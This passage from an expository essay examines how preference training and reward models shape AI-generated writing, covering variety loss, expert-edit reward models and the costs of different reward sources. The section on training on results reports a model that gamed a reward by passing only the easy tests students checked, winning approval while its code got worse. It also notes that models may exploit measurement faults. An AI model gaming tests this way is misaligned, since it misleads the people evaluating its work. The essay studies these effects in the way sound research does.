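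Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their main test treats every rating as independent, even though the ratings came from about 200 people and covered only 30 pairs. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, which gives the same 52.4%, with a standard error of about 1.6 points. They report that this differs significantly from zero, but the relevant comparison is with 50%, and the result is only 1.5 standard errors above that. If there were no preference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in eight.

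The raters chose the version containing "nuanced" only 46.6% of the time, even though that word increased more than any other. Perhaps they recognised it as a chatbot word. The results modestly support the idea that raters' tastes explain the overused words. The experiment didn't involve training a model, so it can't show that the raters' choices would produce the observed increase.

A preference this slight could still matter, because preference training can magnify it. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) analyses what happens when developers maximise the reward minus a penalty, β, for moving away from the starting model. If the Bradley–Terry model fits people's choices, the best policy for two outputs a and b is

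final odds of a = starting odds of a × (odds that people prefer a)^(1/β)

Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to write either of two versions, and people prefer one of them 52.4% of the time, which is odds of 1.10 to 1. The fully trained model writes that version 72% of the time with β at 0.1, and more than 99.9% of the time with β at 0.01.

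The formula also implies that training can nearly eliminate writing that only a minority prefers. In the earlier example of the two rain poems, 66 of 100 voters chose the neat one. Even with β at 0.1, the trained model would write the neat kind 99.9% of the time, so the third of voters who preferred the odd poem would almost never get one like it. Developers normally stop training well before a model reaches this theoretical optimum, so real models should be less extreme.

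### Loss of variety

Lu and colleagues made an early measurement in 2024 using the Creativity Index, which is lower when more of a text can be pieced together from phrases on the web. Marco and colleagues report that RLHF lowered the index by about 30%, and that professional writers scored 66% higher than language models. Newer models have replaced the ones Lu and colleagues measured. The index also measures only how unusual the wording is, and unusual wording can be bad.

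*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a more recent model, OLMo 32B, at four stages of training: the base model, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to imitate example answers, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check. At every stage, the model continued the same human stories from the same points. The stories included 3,023 from *The New Yorker* and smaller sets by workshop writers and users of a free publishing site.

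Li and colleagues measured how far the topic moved from each sentence to the next. Human writers tend to stay on a topic for a few sentences and then jump, so the sizes of their moves are uneven. On the *New Yorker* stories, the base model's moves were 8.0% less uneven than the human writers'. This gap grew to 15.1% after SFT and about 22% after DPO. Preference training (DPO) added about a third of the final gap, and slightly more than a third was already present in the base model, which had not learned from human ratings. The increase between the base model and SFT is harder to interpret because the prompt changed too. The base model saw only the opening of the story, while the later versions received an instruction in a chat format.

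Moments of conflict, surprise and curiosity also became rarer. The style of the continuations came to depend very little on the story the model was continuing. Human stories from the three sources differed clearly in style, but more than 90% of that difference had disappeared from the model's continuations by the final stage. These are automatic measurements and don't show whether readers would mind. If general readers like smooth, predictable prose, some might prefer the flatter versions.

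Researchers disagree about when models lose variety. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reports that outputs are strikingly similar after SFT, before any preference training. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some model families lose most of their variety during SFT and others during DPO, and SFT can also increase variety, depending on the model and the data. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) attributes the loss to the data developers use in these later stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites evidence that the chat format itself narrows a model's output. Comparing a raw base model with a finished chatbot therefore exaggerates the effect of preference training.

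Measures of variety also count bad outputs. A base model may produce a wider range of stories partly because many of them make no sense. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* cites a study in which the high-quality outputs of preference-trained models were more varied than those of other models. The right amount of variety also depends on the task, since a developer wants many different birthday poems but only one answer to a sum.

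*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) describes further training of a small Llama model with DPO and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Both methods generally raised the score from a reward model, but neither always improved the answers when they were measured against a checklist for the particular task.

Ordinary preference data can't correct very well for sameness across a model's answers, because a rater compares two answers to one prompt. If a model gives every story the same ending, each rater may be seeing that ending for the first time. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024) in which AI help raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. Adding raters would not reveal the similarity unless they saw many stories together.

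### Rewards built from professional edits

Trained writers can supply the preferences instead. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) used 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that trained writers had edited. The writers made an average of about eight edits per paragraph, and each paragraph has a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. An edit implies a preference, since the writer presumably thought the new version was better. The two versions also say much the same thing, so they differ mostly in the quality of the writing.

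The researchers trained ModernBERT, a small language model that reads text but doesn't generate it, to predict the score of a single paragraph and to pick the better of two. Each of the 1,000 training pairs gave four examples: one score for each version, and the pair in both orders. The training penalty was the squared error for scores and the penalty from the rain-poem example for pairs.

Across five sets of human judgements about writing, the reward model agreed with people 74.3% of the time on average, while GPT-4o did so 40.9% of the time. One set, which pairs human texts with AI ones, inflates the reward model's average. The model got 99.8% of those pairs right, but a commercial AI detector got 100%, so recognising AI prose was enough to do well. Across the other four sets the reward model averaged about 68%. It learned something besides how to spot AI, because it was right on 67.3%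 of pairs in which people had written both texts. OpenAI's o1, with no special training, was right on 68.7% of the same pairs.

The fifth set consists of votes by ordinary users of a site where people compare chatbots. The reward model, which had learned from expert edits, predicted 51.0% of these votes correctly, barely better than chance. This would fit with experts and general readers wanting different things, but the votes may also simply be noisy, since several general-purpose models got only 55% to 60% of them right. The users were also judging different texts from those the experts edited, some of them up to 2,500 words long.

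Chakrabarty and colleagues then checked whether experts liked the reward model's choices. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Versions of the same models that had learned from the writers' edits produced 20 revisions of each draft, and the reward model picked the best one. Nine writers from leading MFA programmes ranked that revision, a randomly chosen revision and the first draft. Three writers judged each set.

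The chosen revision had an average rank of 1.58, where 1 is best, compared with 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the first draft. So three quarters of the improvement came from choosing among the revisions, and one quarter from revising. The researchers had already dropped every revision that scored below the first draft, so the random revision also came from a filtered set. When the reward model scored two texts within half a point of each other, an individual writer agreed with its choice only 55% of the time. Agreement rose to 80% when the gap was more than three points.

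Experts preferred the results, but the test involved little optimization against the reward model, which only had to choose the best of 20 revisions. Nobody used its scores to train a writing model. Thousands of rounds of reinforcement learning might well produce texts that score highly for the wrong reasons, such as avoiding clichés while saying nothing. In the MFA study, fine-tuning on authors' complete works also won over MFA readers, and that method has no reward model for a writing model to exploit.

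A later version of the reward model has another weakness, because some of its training scores reflect who wrote a paragraph rather than how good it is. The researchers added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by MFA students, each scored 7.5. The new version gave award-winning authors a median of 8.9 and various language models medians between 4.8 and 6.6. When the prompts supplied most of the content, the newest models rose to about 7, and MFA students working from the same content scored 8.6. Some of the gap between human and AI writing may reflect quality, but the reward model had been trained on high scores for human writing.

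### Training on results

In tasks with a right answer, a developer can reward correctness directly. Wen and colleagues also trained models this way, instead of using a reward that imitated human approval. The models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. The training method was the same, so the difference came from the reward.

In their programming task, the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, chosen to imitate what the students checked. The full set had 34 tests on average. Training greatly increased approval but barely improved performance on the full set. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full tests, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3%. The students approved the trained model's program because it passed every test they had written. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the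 code may also have become hard to read because the training allowed only short outputs, which could encourage dense programs.

Rewarding results can also reduce variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* cites a study of reasoning problems in which models trained with verifiable rewards did worse than their base models when both had many attempts. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt, while the trained model always solves 40 of them and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 40 and the base model about 10. With 30 attempts, the trained model still solves 40, but the base model solves about 96 (1 − 0.9³⁰). Looking for one excellent research idea among hundreds is more like having 30 attempts than one.

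Training a model to produce better research ideas is harder, because someone or something has to carry out each idea before there is a result to reward. Li and Chen describe a common alternative, in which research agents use the results of their experiments to propose the next round of ideas. By late 2025 several agents, including Dolphin, DeepScientist and Kosmos, worked this way. Most agents of this kind put the results into a prompt that they later discard, so a bad result can improve the next idea in the same project, but the model doesn't learn from it for future projects.

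Si and others have begun to use execution results to train models. Li and Chen propose that models also learn from records of how real projects developed, including each result and the change it led to. A model would learn to predict a project's next step, such as a new experiment or a revision to one part of the method, instead of a complete idea. Li and Chen haven't yet shown that models trained this way have better ideas.

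It takes fewer resources to reward an idea for how promising its text looks, using either a checklist of desirable qualities (a rubric) or a prediction of its results. The risk is that the judge may prefer a worse idea that sounds better. In Li and Chen's blind test, the untested rewrite was preferred to the tested version in ten of 26 pairs. Letting the judge look up related literature didn't prevent this. If the tested versions were better, 38% of those judgements would train the model to favour the worse version. Aouad and colleagues found that random errors at about that rate do limited harm, but these errors may not be random. An untested rewrite can contain any claim, so the judge may systematically favour bold ones.

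Running the experiments avoids this problem but creates others. If an AI agent carries out the ideas, the idea-writing model may learn to propose ideas that the agent can easily implement. It may also learn to exploit faults in the measurement, such as overlap between the training and test data, which Yamada and colleagues found in their accepted paper. A developer could reduce this risk by having people replicate a sample of the successful ideas.

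### Cost, speed and coverage

| Source of the reward | Cost of one judgement | Time | What it can cover | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users and hurried raters | Almost nothing for a thumbs vote; $1.50 or $3 per story question for Wen and colleagues | Seconds to minutes | Almost any request | Persuasive errors, flattery, sameness across texts |
| Trained writers | About $10 to rank three short texts for Chakrabarty and colleagues | Probably minutes | Prose of a kind they know well | What other readers enjoy; whether untested claims are true |
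| Test results | Almost nothing for a program's tests; about $2,800 per project in the Stanford experiment | Seconds to three months | Work with a measurable result | Whatever the test leaves out |

Chakrabarty and colleagues used only 1,000 edited pairs for training, but completing that many research projects would cost about $2.8 million at the Stanford price. Project results are therefore more practical for checking a reward model than for training one. For a little over $110,000, a developer could carry out 20 ideas that the reward model rated highly and 20 that it rated poorly, and see whether the first group did better. With so few projects, the check would detect only a large difference.

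Expert judgements of short texts are much cheaper, so researchers could use them to test the main inference from the rating studies. None of the training experiments above used two groups' choices between the same texts. General readers and MFA writers could each judge the same 1,000 pairs of stories, and researchers could train one copy of a model on each group's choices. At the rates in the MFA study, the writers' judgements would cost at most $10,000. New readers from both groups would then compare the two copies' stories without knowing which copy wrote which. If both groups preferred the copy trained on the writers' choices, developers could use expert judgements without disappointing general readers. If each group preferred the copy trained on its own group's choices, developers would have to choose one copy or offer both.
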